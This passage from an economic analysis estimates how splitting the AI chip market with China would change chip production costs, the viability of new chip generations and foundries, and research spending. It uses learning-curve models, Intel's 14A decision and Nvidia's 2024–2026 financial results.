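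This assumes that the lost share stays constant. If Chinese demand would have grown faster than demand elsewhere, the lost share rises every year, and costs fall more slowly than they otherwise would for as long as that continues. But China's share of demand for Nvidia's chips has been falling, and the cost gap narrows while that lasts.

### Which output counts

The table treats lost sales as lost output, which is not always right. During the current chip shortage, chips barred from China go to other buyers, so manufacturers gain just as much production experience and the cost increase is close to zero until supply catches up with demand.

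The lost shares are also measured in revenue, but learning in factories depends on how many wafers they make. If a split removes chips that are cheaper than average, as the H20 was, the share of wafers lost is larger than the share of revenue lost.

AI chips use only about 12% of advanced processor output but over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. If AI chip output falls by 10%, the processor lines lose about 1.2% of their volume, and their unit cost rises by 0.4%. The memory and packaging lines lose about 9%, and their unit cost rises by about 3.5%, assuming the same learning rate. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's production cost includes $900 for the processor and about $5,000 for memory, packaging and failed packages. Together, the increases add roughly $180 to a chip that costs $6,400 to make, or just under 3%.

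Buyers would barely notice an extra $180 on a chip that sells for $30,000 or more. Even the full 20% cost increase in the Two blocs scenario would add about $1,300, or 4% of the selling price. Applying the learning-curve percentage directly to the selling price therefore overstates the loss of price-performance about fivefold. These estimates hold only while Nvidia's margins are so high. A seller with thin margins would have to pass on nearly all of the cost increase.

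In the Wider split, it matters more who the seller is. Long estimates for ITIF that American firms would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, but that other firms outside China would pick up about $62 billion of that. The industry outside China would lose about $15 billion of sales overall, or a little over 2% of the 2024 world total. If all these firms learned together through the same foundries and toolmakers, their unit costs would rise by about 1%. The 10% in the table applies to a producer that cannot learn from the firms that took its customers, such as an American company with its own factories. An American designer that uses TSMC would see an increase much closer to 1%.

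Lost volume could also raise prices by weakening a foundry's incentive to sell cheaply at first to gain experience from higher volume. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese prices would typically be about 9% higher if TSMC and other foundries there ignored the benefit of learning. The incentive depends on how large future output is compared with experience so far, so a split that cut future output by 10% would remove at most about a tenth of the discount, or less than 1% of the price.

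### What a new generation keeps

The learning curve partly starts again with each new process. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one DRAM generation clearly lowered costs in the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered the market with no experience of the older product, and five established firms left. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROM, another type of memory chip. Goldberg and colleagues' result for foundries lies between the two. They found that a foundry learns about 18% as much from a wafer made with a different technology as from one made with the same technology.

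If learning restarts with each chip generation, a generation launched after the split has no earlier output to learn from, so the full cost increase applies from the first wafer instead of building up over several years. But output also grows much faster at the start of a generation, which shortens the delays. If cumulative output doubles every three months, the delays shrink to about two weeks in the Present split, five in the Wider split and ten in Two blocs.

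When growth is slow, the formula gives delays of three or five years, which can be as long as a chip generation. DRAM generations lasted three to five years in Irwin and Klenow's data, and Nvidia now aims for a new design every year. When the calculated delay is longer than the generation, producers move on before they catch up, so the loss is better described as a higher cost for that generation than as a delay.

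### Does volume cut costs, or does time?

So far the calculation has assumed that making more chips causes costs to fall. But a fall in cost also leads people to buy more chips, and costs may fall for reasons that have nothing to do with volume, such as better tools from other industries. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how these causes mix. If output grows steadily, a simple comparison of cost and cumulative output gives

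measured exponent = (h + b × d) ÷ (h × e + d)

where h is the yearly fall in cost that would happen anyway, d is the yearly growth in demand at constant prices, and e is how strongly buyers react to price. Suppose that volume teaches nothing at all, so b is zero. If costs fall by 15% a year regardless, demand grows by 20% a year, and e is 1.8, the measured exponent is 0.32. That corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, the usual figure for chips, in an industry without any learning from volume.

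Forecasting tests do not settle how much lost volume raises chip costs, because a formula based on time predicts costs almost as well as one based on cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on cost data for 62 technologies, repeatedly making forecasts as if from an earlier date and checking them against actual costs. Wright's law, another name for the learning curve, did best. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

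Nagy and colleagues explain why Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart, a point Devendra Sahal had worked out earlier. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate and cost falls at a steady rate, plotting one against the other always produces a learning curve, whichever caused the other. Output grew roughly this way for almost all of the 62 technologies. The two laws give different predictions only if output departs from its trend, as it does in a market split. In the Present split, Wright's law predicts that chips will eventually cost 4% more to make than they otherwise would, while Moore's law predicts no difference.

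Adding a time trend to the statistics is a poor way to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, because time and cumulative output rise together. When Irwin and Klenow added one, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%, but the rate for 1M chips fell from 18% to 1.3% and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19% to 32%. Goldberg and colleagues partly address the problem by allowing costs to change from quarter to quarter for all foundries at once. This keeps general progress from counting as learning, but progress in one technology that would have happened anyway might still count.

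The Second World War provides a better test. The American military bought weapons because it needed them in battle, not because they had become cheap, and its orders rose sharply and then fell. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. So cost did not depend on the current rate of production, though one model is not enough to tell whether experience or time lowered it.

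Lafond and colleagues separated the two by pooling three large sets of data:

| Wartime data | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. If the same held for chips, the exponent b would be half as large, and costs in the three scenarios would rise by about 2%, 5% and 10%. The delays would also halve, because the part of the decline that comes with time would continue after the split. With output doubling every year, they would be about 1, 2.5 and 4.5 months.

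Nobody has a comparable experiment for chips. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in very large numbers, while chip makers keep changing the process. The evidence is still strong enough to treat 4%, 10% and 20% as the upper end of the range rather than the middle.

Lafond and colleagues could not observe research spending either, and they treat experience as a stand-in for everything that grows with production. In a chip company, this includes research funded by sales. Adding the full effect of a smaller research budget to the full learning effect therefore counts part of the loss twice.

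## Estimating which new chip generations still pay for themselves

When a company sells fewer chips, each one costs slightly more to produce, and there are fewer sales to cover the project's fixed costs. A company that expects too few sales to cover those costs will not start the project. The third step of the calculation is to find which projects would not be started in each scenario.

### What a generation costs before the first sale

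Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers each have their own fixed costs, and each of them recovers the money from a different number of sales.

A chip designer pays for engineers, design software and test versions of the chip. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, has estimated that designing one complex chip for a 2-nanometre process costs about $725 million, up from $542 million at 5 nanometres. Developing a leading AI chip costs far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that the company had spent about $10 billion developing Blackwell, which includes several chips as well as software and networking.

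A foundry pays to develop the manufacturing process. TSMC spent about $6.4 billion on research in 2024, and *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024), an economic study of foundries, notes that it upgrades its process every two to three years. At that pace, TSMC spends roughly $16 billion on research per generation, although some of the money goes to older or specialised processes. The foundry also needs a factory. *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing* (Zhuo and Tiew) reports that a leading-edge plant now costs more than $10 billion, up from roughly $5 billion in the 2010s and under $1 billion before 2000. A foundry that expects fewer orders can build fewer factories, so only the first factory is a fixed cost.

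Toolmakers spread their research over the fewest sales. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Its total research budget was €4.3 billion in 2024, when it sold 44 EUV machines. Chinese companies are not allowed to buy those machines, but their purchases of older types help pay for research on the newest.

All these costs keep rising. Miao finds that the equipment for a factory of a given size costs about 26% more with each process generation, and estimates that research costs rise by about 29%.

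### Average cost and the break-even point

The average cost of a chip or wafer is

average cost = c + F ÷ V

where c is the cost of producing one more unit, F is the fixed cost and V is the number sold over the life of the generation. If the selling price is p, the project breaks even at

break-even volume = F ÷ (p − c)

For Blackwell, the fixed cost F is about $10 billion. A B200 sells for at least $30,000 and costs about $6,400 to make, which leaves $23,600 per chip to cover F. Nvidia therefore breaks even after selling about 424,000 chips, which is less than two weeks of its data centre sales in late 2026. Losing 10%, 24% or 40% of its buyers would not make such a design unprofitable.

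A manufacturing process has a narrower margin, especially for a foundry that is not the market leader. Suppose all foundries together will sell 5 million wafers of a new generation at $30,000 each, roughly the price news reports give for TSMC's N2, and the leader spends $16 billion on research and $15,000 on each wafer, including the cost of the factory. The other inputs come from Miao. When four foundries offered the same technology, TSMC had 64.2% of sales and GlobalFoundries 11.7%, and GlobalFoundries' unit cost was about 1.56 times TSMC's. Followers also learn from the leader, so they pay about 22% as much for the same research effort.

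| Scenario | Leader's average cost per wafer | Follower's average cost per wafer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | $20,000 | $29,400 | $30,000 |
| Present split | $20,500 | $30,100 | $30,000 |
| Wider split | $21,600 | $31,300 | $30,000 |
| Two blocs | $23,300 | $33,400 | $30,000 |

The leader makes money in every row. The follower makes a little money in an open market but loses money if 10% of sales disappear. The 5 million wafers and the $15,000 are assumptions that put the follower close to breaking even, and in a market twice as large it would make money in all three scenarios. The 22% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 92%. At the top of that range, the follower would lose money even without a market split.

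The formula leaves out the delay between research spending and sales. If a foundry spends its research money an average of four years before the sales arrive and needs a 10% yearly return, the break-even volume rises by almost half.

Fixed costs therefore have a threshold effect. When the market shrinks, a firm well above its break-even volume keeps its plans and earns less from them, while a firm just above it may cancel a generation or stop competing. Because the same 10% loss of sales can leave TSMC's plans unchanged and end a rival's programme, multiplying the lost share of sales by a constant is a poor way to estimate how much innovation slows.

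Sales late in a generation's life also help pay for it. Zhuo and Tiew simulated the profits of a large TSMC factory using data from 2004 to 2015. American buyers dominated demand when a technology was new, and Chinese buyers became more important as it matured. A split that doesn't affect the first two years of sales can therefore still remove some of the later income a foundry expected. In the simulations, combinations of American export controls and Chinese subsidies cut TSMC's profits by $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion.

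### Projects that fell below the line

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process and turned to specialised chips. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, said in the same year that it would not return to competing at 7 nanometres. AMD, GlobalFoundries' largest customer, moved its new designs to TSMC, and IBM went to Samsung. The industry still reached each new generation, with TSMC beginning mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 3 nanometres in 2022, but buyers lost a competing supplier that might have lowered prices.

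The abandoned move to 450-millimetre wafers shows how a whole generation can disappear. Leading factories have used 300-millimetre wafers since around 2000 and still do. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a factory could make more chips with each pass through its machines. Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed a consortium in Albany, New York, in 2011 to develop the tools. But if each machine processed 2.25 times the area in the same time, chip makers would need fewer than half as many machines for the same output. Toolmakers would have had to redesign their products in order to sell fewer of them, and only a few chip makers were large enough to buy the new machines. ASML paused its work in late 2013, when its customers no longer had firm plans for the larger wafers, and the consortium wound down around the end of 2016.

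China had little to do with either case. Both projects needed a larger market than they had, and neither the firm nor the consortium found anyone else to cover the shortfall.

### Ways to get a project over the line

Customers can pay some of the fixed cost themselves. In 2012 ASML asked its three largest customers to help fund research, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion over five years. They also bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion. Intel assigned €553 million of its research money to tools for 450-millimetre wafers and €276 million to EUV. The deal helped to produce EUV, which reached mass production around 2019, but it also funded the 450-millimetre wafer project, which failed.

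The arrangement worked because each customer expected to gain far more from EUV than it paid. When a toolmaker has only a few buyers, a project should be judged by whether it pays off for the toolmaker and its customers combined. Splitting the market removes some of these possible backers, and in the Two blocs scenario the Chinese backers would have to pay for a separate EUV programme.

Intel's 14A process, the planned successor to its current 18A, is a more recent test. In July 2025 Intel told investors that it might "pause or discontinue" 14A and later processes without a significant outside customer. CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell* reported this warning and Intel's admission that it had not yet won such a customer for any process. Futurum's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, explaining that Intel's own products could earn a reasonable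 return on every process up to 18A, but that the higher capital cost of 14A required "both Intel products and a meaningful external customer". In *Steps in the Right Direction*, a letter to employees, Tan (2025) promised "no more blank checks" and tied spending on 14A to confirmed orders.

A year later Intel went ahead. Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, said that the company had decided to "fully commit" to mass production of 14A in 2028 because of progress with outside customers and stronger demand for Intel's own chips. The demand for its own chips probably mattered more. Outside customers brought Intel's foundry business only $293 million that quarter, about 5% of the foundry's revenue, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026) attributes the decision to demand for Intel's processors. Sales of Intel's data centre and AI division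 were 59% higher than a year before, and in the next quarter they were up 78%, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

Intel has since made progress in attracting outside customers. In September Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said that talks about 14A had moved on to how much capacity Intel could offer (van Gerven, 2026, *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process*). In November Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A, without naming it (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the foundry's work for outside customers as unfinished.

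Governments can also change the result. In August 2025, a month after Intel's warning, the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the company for a stake of about 10%. Nobody knows whether Intel would have made the same decision on 14A without that support.

Losing the Chinese market could matter more to Intel than to any other American firm, because Intel has been close to the point where a new chip generation no longer pays for itself and it depends heavily on China. It billed about 29% of its 2024 revenue there, although many of those chips went into computers for export. The Present split would hardly affect Intel because it covers only AI chips. The Wider split would take away more than a quarter of its sales, which could have ended its 14A process in a year like 2025.

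### When a foundry drops out

More than 20 firms could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. Today TSMC, Samsung and Intel can, and China's SMIC is trying to catch up. Miao uses a model to explain how the number fell and how a split would affect the remaining firms.

In the model, foundries move up one process generation at a time, and the leader earns most of the profit. Each firm chooses how much effort to put into the next step. If r is the discounted gain from success divided by the unit cost of research, the best effort gives

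chance of success = 1 − 1 ÷ √r

as long as r is above 1. If r is 1 or less, the firm does no research. Suppose that the gain shrinks in proportion to the market. A leader with r = 4 has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, which drops to 47% in the Present split, 43% in the Wider split and 35% in Two blocs. A laggard with r = 1.2 starts at 9%. Its chance falls to 4% in the Present split and to zero in the other two. These values of r are illustrative, but the pattern comes from the model: a smaller market slows the leader a little and stops the laggard.

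When a foundry drops out, the remaining ones charge more. If a 1% price increase cuts demand by about 1.5%, as Miao estimates, equally efficient foundries would charge 1.29 times their cost when there are three of them, 1.5 times when there are two, and three times when only one is left. Going from three to two would therefore raise the wafer price by 17%, and going from two to one would double it. Nvidia pays about $900 for the processor in a B200, which sells for $30,000 or more. Going from three foundries to two would add about $150 to the chip's cost, and going from two to one would add about $900, or only about 3% of the selling price, unless the monopolist also slowed development of the next process.

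Miao also simulated rules that keep TSMC and Samsung from building factories in China. The rules raise SMIC's research costs by cutting off know-how, but they also reserve more of the Chinese market for SMIC when trade breaks down. If the chance of a trade disruption is 20%, SMIC's gain from moving from 7 to 5 nanometres is 113% higher with the rules than without them. If disruption is certain, the rules stop SMIC's progress only if they triple its research costs. When firms on one side of a trade split lose a market, a new chip generation can therefore start to pay for itself for a firm on the other side.

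The model probably understates the market these firms now face, because its data end in 2023 and its estimates of each country's market size are based on shipments of computers, phones and tablets. AI demand raises r for every foundry at once. Intel had been close to giving up, and its return to 14A is what the model would predict if its r rose back above 1. The model also leaves out learning from production, so its estimates exclude cost increases from lost experience.

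### Longer gaps between releases

Even if a chip designer can still afford every generation, it might release them less often. The following simple model is illustrative and does not come from the literature.

Suppose that each release costs F. As a product ages, customers delay purchases or go to rivals, and the firm loses profit at a rate that grows steadily with the product's age. At age t the rate is a × M × t, where M is the size of the market and a measures how quickly products lose their appeal. If the firm releases a product every T years, it loses aMT²/2 in each cycle, so its yearly cost is

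yearly cost = F ÷ T + aMT ÷ 2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

best interval = √(2F ÷ (aM))

If a split removes a share s of the market, the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1−s). A 10% smaller market, for example, lengthens the interval by only about 5%.

If every release brings the same improvement, a longer interval between releases slows progress for as long as the split lasts. If improvements accumulate between releases, as better processes and memory become available, the pace stays the same and buyers only use slightly older designs on average. The table starts from a 12-month interval and the 49% yearly trend in price-performance.

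| Scenario | Best interval | Yearly gain if each release brings the same improvement | Added average age if improvements pile up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 12 months | 49% | none |
| Present split | 12.6 months | 46% | 0.3 months |
| Wider split | 13.8 months | 42% | 0.9 months |
| Two blocs | 15.5 months | 36% | 1.7 months |

Real releases fall somewhere between the extremes in the two columns on the right. Adding the full effect of smaller research budgets to an estimate based on the middle column would count some of that effect twice, because releasing fewer products is one way of spending less on research.

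Even the milder column may be too pessimistic for Nvidia. With F at $10 billion, a 12-month interval is best only if a year-old product loses profit at a rate of $20 billion a year, about 4% of Nvidia's current revenue. A year-old AI chip probably loses more than that to a rival's new one. If the rate were 20% of revenue, the best interval would be under six months, and a 40% loss of sales would lengthen it only to about seven months. Nvidia doesn't release chips that often because designing one takes a year or longer and customers need time to install the previous one. When engineering sets the pace, losing part of the market does not change it. The formula is a better fit for a smaller designer or a cheaper product that few customers buy.

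### Can AI demand carry several designs?

Two older arguments hold that rising fixed costs will slow computing even without a political split.

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how, for decades, everybody bought the same general-purpose processors, and their combined spending paid for the next generation, which attracted more buyers. Specialised chips break this cycle because they do a few tasks much faster, and the users who switch to them stop paying for improvements to general-purpose processors.

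Switching to specialised chips is easier to justify when general-purpose chips improve slowly. A specialised chip that is ten times faster keeps its lead for about six years if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, as they did in the early 2000s, but for about 30 years if they improve by 8%. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that for a 100-fold speed-up, the number of chips needed to justify a specialised design falls from about 83,000 at the faster rate to about 15,000 at the slower one. Users with unusual or small-scale tasks keep using general-purpose chips, which improve ever more slowly.

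Splitting the market by country works the same way, since Chinese buyers who switch to Huawei stop contributing to Nvidia's next design. But evidence since 2021 partly contradicts the prediction. AI buyers now spend enough for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each to recover the cost of their own designs. Tan and Zinsner attribute much of the growth in Intel's server chips to AI systems that need more ordinary processors alongside the specialised ones, and this demand helped to pay for 14A. Competing designers also share foundries and tools, so the largest fixed costs are still spread across the whole market unless it splits into blocs with their own foundries.

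In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern Branwen considered whether governments could delay computer emulation of human brains, which would need enormous computing power. That power depends on ever more advanced chip factories, which are so expensive that few companies can build them. Governments could therefore slow the whole field by regulating a small number of sites. Chip manufacturing has become more concentrated since then, which supports the argument. The argument is relevant to a market split because each factory needs a huge volume of sales, so anything that shrinks the market could prevent the next one from being built.

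How likely that is depends on whether the market grows faster than the fixed cost. Miao's figures imply that the fixed costs of a new process rise by about 10% to 15% a year. In *Foundry 2.0*, a forecast by the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects foundry sales to grow 24% in 2026. While both rates last, the market grows by roughly 8% to 13% a year relative to the fixed cost. That growth would make up for the Present split in about a year, the Wider split in two to four years and Two blocs in four to seven. Before the AI boom, when foundry sales often grew more slowly than costs, the same losses could have been permanent for a weaker firm.

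AI demand may not keep growing like this. If AI companies cut their spending, foundries and toolmakers would already have committed money to processes that need a larger market, and the missing Chinese sales would matter most then. The Present split probably cancels no generation and removes no leading foundry. In the Wider split, there is some chance that Intel gives up leading-edge manufacturing in a downturn. That chance is higher in Two blocs, where Samsung's foundry business could also be at risk.

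## Estimating how lost sales change research spending

A chip company that loses customers may keep its release schedule but put less work into each new chip. American chip firms spent $56.2 billion on research in 2024, and two studies that warn against export controls predict that losing China would cut that spending by about a quarter or more. Nvidia has since lost nearly all of its Chinese data centre sales and more than doubled its research budget. This doesn't rule out the studies' prediction, because lost sales can affect research in two ways, and Nvidia's accounts are good evidence about only one of them.

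### Less cash or a smaller reward

Through the cash route, a company that pays for research out of its income has less to spend when its income falls. Through the reward route, even a company with plenty of money has less reason to spend on research, because a better chip earns less when fewer customers can buy it.

Suppose Nvidia has an idea that would raise its sales by 1%. With potential sales of $513 billion a year, including the $50 billion that Chinese buyers might add, the idea would bring in about $3.8 billion of gross profit at Nvidia's margin of roughly 75%. Without the Chinese sales, it would bring in about $3.5 billion. Losing those sales would stop the idea only if it costs between $3.5 billion and $3.8 billion. How far research falls therefore depends on how many projects are profitable only with the Chinese sales. Outsiders can't see a company's list of projects, so economists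 estimate the effect from what companies did when their markets grew or shrank.

If lost sales reduce research by leaving firms short of cash, research should fall soon after income does. It should fall most at firms with small reserves or poor credit, and recover when an investor or a government supplies money. If firms instead cut research because they expect it to earn less, the cuts should begin when managers learn that a market has closed, possibly before sales drop, and companies with plenty of cash should make them too. A grant with no conditions would then do little, because each project would still earn less than before.

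### The industry's arithmetic

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a study by the consulting firm BCG for SIA, the chip makers' trade association, describes a "virtuous circle" in which large sales fund research, research produces better chips, and better chips win more sales. It estimates that a complete ban on selling to Chinese customers would cut American chip firms' revenue by $83 billion, or 37% of the 2018 total. Research spending would fall by at least $12 billion, or 30%, if firms kept devoting about the same share of revenue to it. If they instead maintained the returns shareholders expected, the cut could reach 60%.

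Part of that $83 billion loss results from the research cuts. In the BCG model, American firms lose $58 billion of sales directly, or 26%, and another $25 billion when weaker research leads customers to switch to better products. Using the full 37% as the lost market when estimating how research responds would therefore count the effect of the research cuts twice.

Long used a simpler method for ITIF in 2025:

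research lost = $77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion

$14 billion ÷ $56.2 billion ≈ 24%

American chip firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024. Long's model applies this share to both lost and total revenue, so a different share would change the estimated dollar loss in research but not the percentage loss. That would still be 24%, the share of revenue lost. The model therefore cannot be evidence that research falls in proportion to sales, because Long assumed that it does.

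For partial breaks, the same method gives smaller cuts of $7 billion if American firms lose half their Chinese sales and $3 billion if they lose a quarter. Five years after a full break, Long expects American firms to spend $57 billion on research instead of $72 billion.

These figures are based mostly on reasoning about whether firms have enough cash to fund research. ITIF's 2023 article describes a hypothetical firm with fixed costs 40 times the cost of making one more unit. If the firm must also spend 20% of its revenue on new research, it has to sell more than 250 units before it makes a profit. This example treats research as an expense that sales have to cover, which describes a struggling firm much better than a very profitable one.

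### Testing the arithmetic

Long calls the fixed research share a cautious assumption because firms generally spend a smaller share on research when their revenue falls. Over several years, however, the share has been stable. Varas and Varadarajan count $39 billion of research spending on $226 billion of revenue in 2018, or 17%, which is close to the 2024 share. This supports a proportional response over long periods but doesn't prove one, because successful research also creates sales, and both grow when a new technology makes chips more useful.

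Long expects foreign firms to gain most of the lost sales but does not count the research those firms would do with the money. According to Varas and Varadarajan, chip firms outside the United States spend 7% to 14% of revenue on research. At those rates, the $62 billion of sales that Long expects other firms outside China to gain would pay for $4 billion to $9 billion of research. Research outside China would then fall by roughly $5 billion to $9 billion instead of $14 billion. South Korean memory makers, which supply much of the memory in AI chips, would gain the most sales, $16 billion.

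This correction matters less for AI processors, since most of the buyers that Nvidia loses in China would turn to Huawei and other Chinese designers. Studies disagree on whether such firms then do more research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that Chinese manufacturers raised the share of revenue they spent on research by 16.58% in the year after the United States put them on its restricted lists, with little or no gain in innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending.

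The 2024 baseline is also out of date. Long projects that, without a break, American chip firms would together earn $396 billion a year after five years. Nvidia's sales alone were running at $463 billion a year in October 2026. Nvidia also spends about 7% of its revenue on research, compared with 17.7% for the American chip industry. If Nvidia lost $50 billion of sales, the industry's share would imply $9 billion less research spending, while Nvidia's own share would imply about $3 billion less.

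BCG's milder scenario, which assumed that the restrictions in place around the start of 2020 (mainly on Huawei) would continue, can now be checked. It predicted that within two or three years American firms would lose 16% of their revenue, their share of the world market would fall from 48% to 40%, and their research spending would fall by 13% to 25%. Washington then tightened the restrictions considerably, yet by Long's figures American firms had 50.4% of the market in 2024 and spent over 40% more on research than in 2018. BCG also expected Chinese firms to reach about 7% of the market, but they had 4.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different market data, and the AI boom accounts for some of the American success. Even so, an error of about ten points in market share is large and should lower confidence in BCG's forecast for a full break.

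### Nvidia's research after it lost China

Nvidia's accounts give more direct evidence on the cash route. The table combines Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing, with results Nvidia published in August (Nvidia, 2026) and November. The first row averages two quarters. The research figure for October 2026 is an estimate that assumes research made up 84% of operating costs, as in the previous quarter.

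| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) | Research ($ billion) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and July 2024 (average) | 28.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 10.4% |
| October 2024 | 35.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 9.7% |
| April 2025 | 44.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.1% |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 8.3% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 7.7% |
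| July 2026 | 96.2 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.3% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 9.2 | about 7.7 | about 6.7% |

Operating costs here include research, sales and administration but not the cost of making the chips.

The US restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in early 2025 was close to a test of whether losing cash leads a company to cut research. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April, more than it spent on research in those three months. Its research spending rose the next quarter.

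Nvidia has far more cash than its research requires, so it doesn't need sales to China to fund that research. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than three times what it spent on research, and made an operating profit of $77.5 billion after paying for that research. If it had sold 40% less at the same margin, it would still have earned about $43 billion. In the six months to July it spent $42 billion on shares in other companies and $13 billion on research.

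The reward route is harder to rule out, because Nvidia's research spending might have grown even faster if it had also had Chinese customers. Its accounts do show that managers raise research spending while expecting no revenue from China. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecast operating costs of about $11.0 billion for the quarter after October 2026. The extra week in that quarter explains less than half of the increase.

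The accounts also allow a rough measurement of how research moves with sales. Between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew 2.06-fold and research 1.64-fold:

response = ln(1.64) ÷ ln(2.06) ≈ 0.7

A response of 0.7 means research spending changes by about 0.7% when sales change by 1%. Other pairs of quarters in the table give nearly the same number. The estimate could understate the lasting effect, because hiring engineers takes longer than selling more chips in a shortage. It could also be too high, because the promise of AI would have raised both research spending and revenue even if neither affected the other.

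### Companies without an AI boom

Nvidia is an unusual company, so evidence from other firms is valuable. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the research spending of 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after new controls. The study identified the affected companies from their own statements to investors.

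After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. CSIS doesn't conclude that controls help research, because the affected companies sold AI chips and the tools to make them, so the AI boom helped them most. Its other explanations are government subsidies, the loyalty of the most advanced customers and suppliers, and the large profits of leading firms.

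The US restrictions on sales to Huawei in May 2019 are a more useful case because they came before the AI boom. Over the next two years, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%, while patent filings rose 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. No company told investors that the controls had reduced its innovation. But losing one customer, even a large one, is a much smaller loss than losing a whole country's market, and chip demand rose for everyone during the pandemic. CSIS also chose its companies from a September 2024 stock index, which leaves out any firm that had shrunk too much to be included.

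A larger study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), found more harm. It examined 156 American suppliers, in many industries, whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its restricted lists, and compared them with similar firms of about the same size in the same industry. Revenue at the affected firms fell by 8.6%. Cash flow fell by 20% and operating profit by 25%, both relative to the average for affected firms. Over the next three years, the firms found no replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. Banks lent them less in term loans and charged them more.

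Controls therefore do reduce the money that could pay for research, at least for ordinary firms, but it is less clear whether firms then spend less on research. Affected firms cut their workforce by 6.6% but did not significantly reduce capital spending, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the controls had not changed the firms' long-term investment opportunities much. Research resembles capital spending in that it pays off years later, and employment in that much of the money goes on salaries. The response of research spending to lost sales would be close to zero if it followed capital spending, and 6.6 ÷ 8.6, or about 0.8, if it followed employment.

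### How drug makers respond to the size of a market

Economists have measured how expected sales affect research most carefully in medicine, where population ageing changes the number of likely patients for reasons unrelated to research. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population to predict demand for different types of drug. It found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to 4% to 6% more new drugs of that type.

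There are good reasons not to apply Acemoglu and Linn's estimates directly to chips, where even the lower figure would mean that a 10% smaller market reduces the number of new products by a third. They compared types of drug, and a drug company can move its scientists from a disease with a shrinking market to one with a growing market, so research can shift a lot between diseases without much change in the total. Drug companies can also see an ageing population coming decades ahead, whereas a trade restriction may end with the next summit, which gives chip companies less reason to change their plans.

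Later work found a much weaker effect. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a 1% rise in expected revenue leads to about 0.23% more new drug substances, and that each additional substance requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

Both studies count new drugs rather than research dollars, so their results combine two steps of the chip calculation, the effect of market size on research spending and the effect of research spending on output. If doubling research yields less than twice as many drugs, research spending responds more strongly to market size than the number of new drugs does. The 0.23 is therefore probably too low for research spending. The medical evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but the estimates differ too much to settle its size for chips.

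### Huang, Amodei and the case for selling to China

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are the best-known opponents in the argument over chip sales to China, and their disagreement is only partly about research money.

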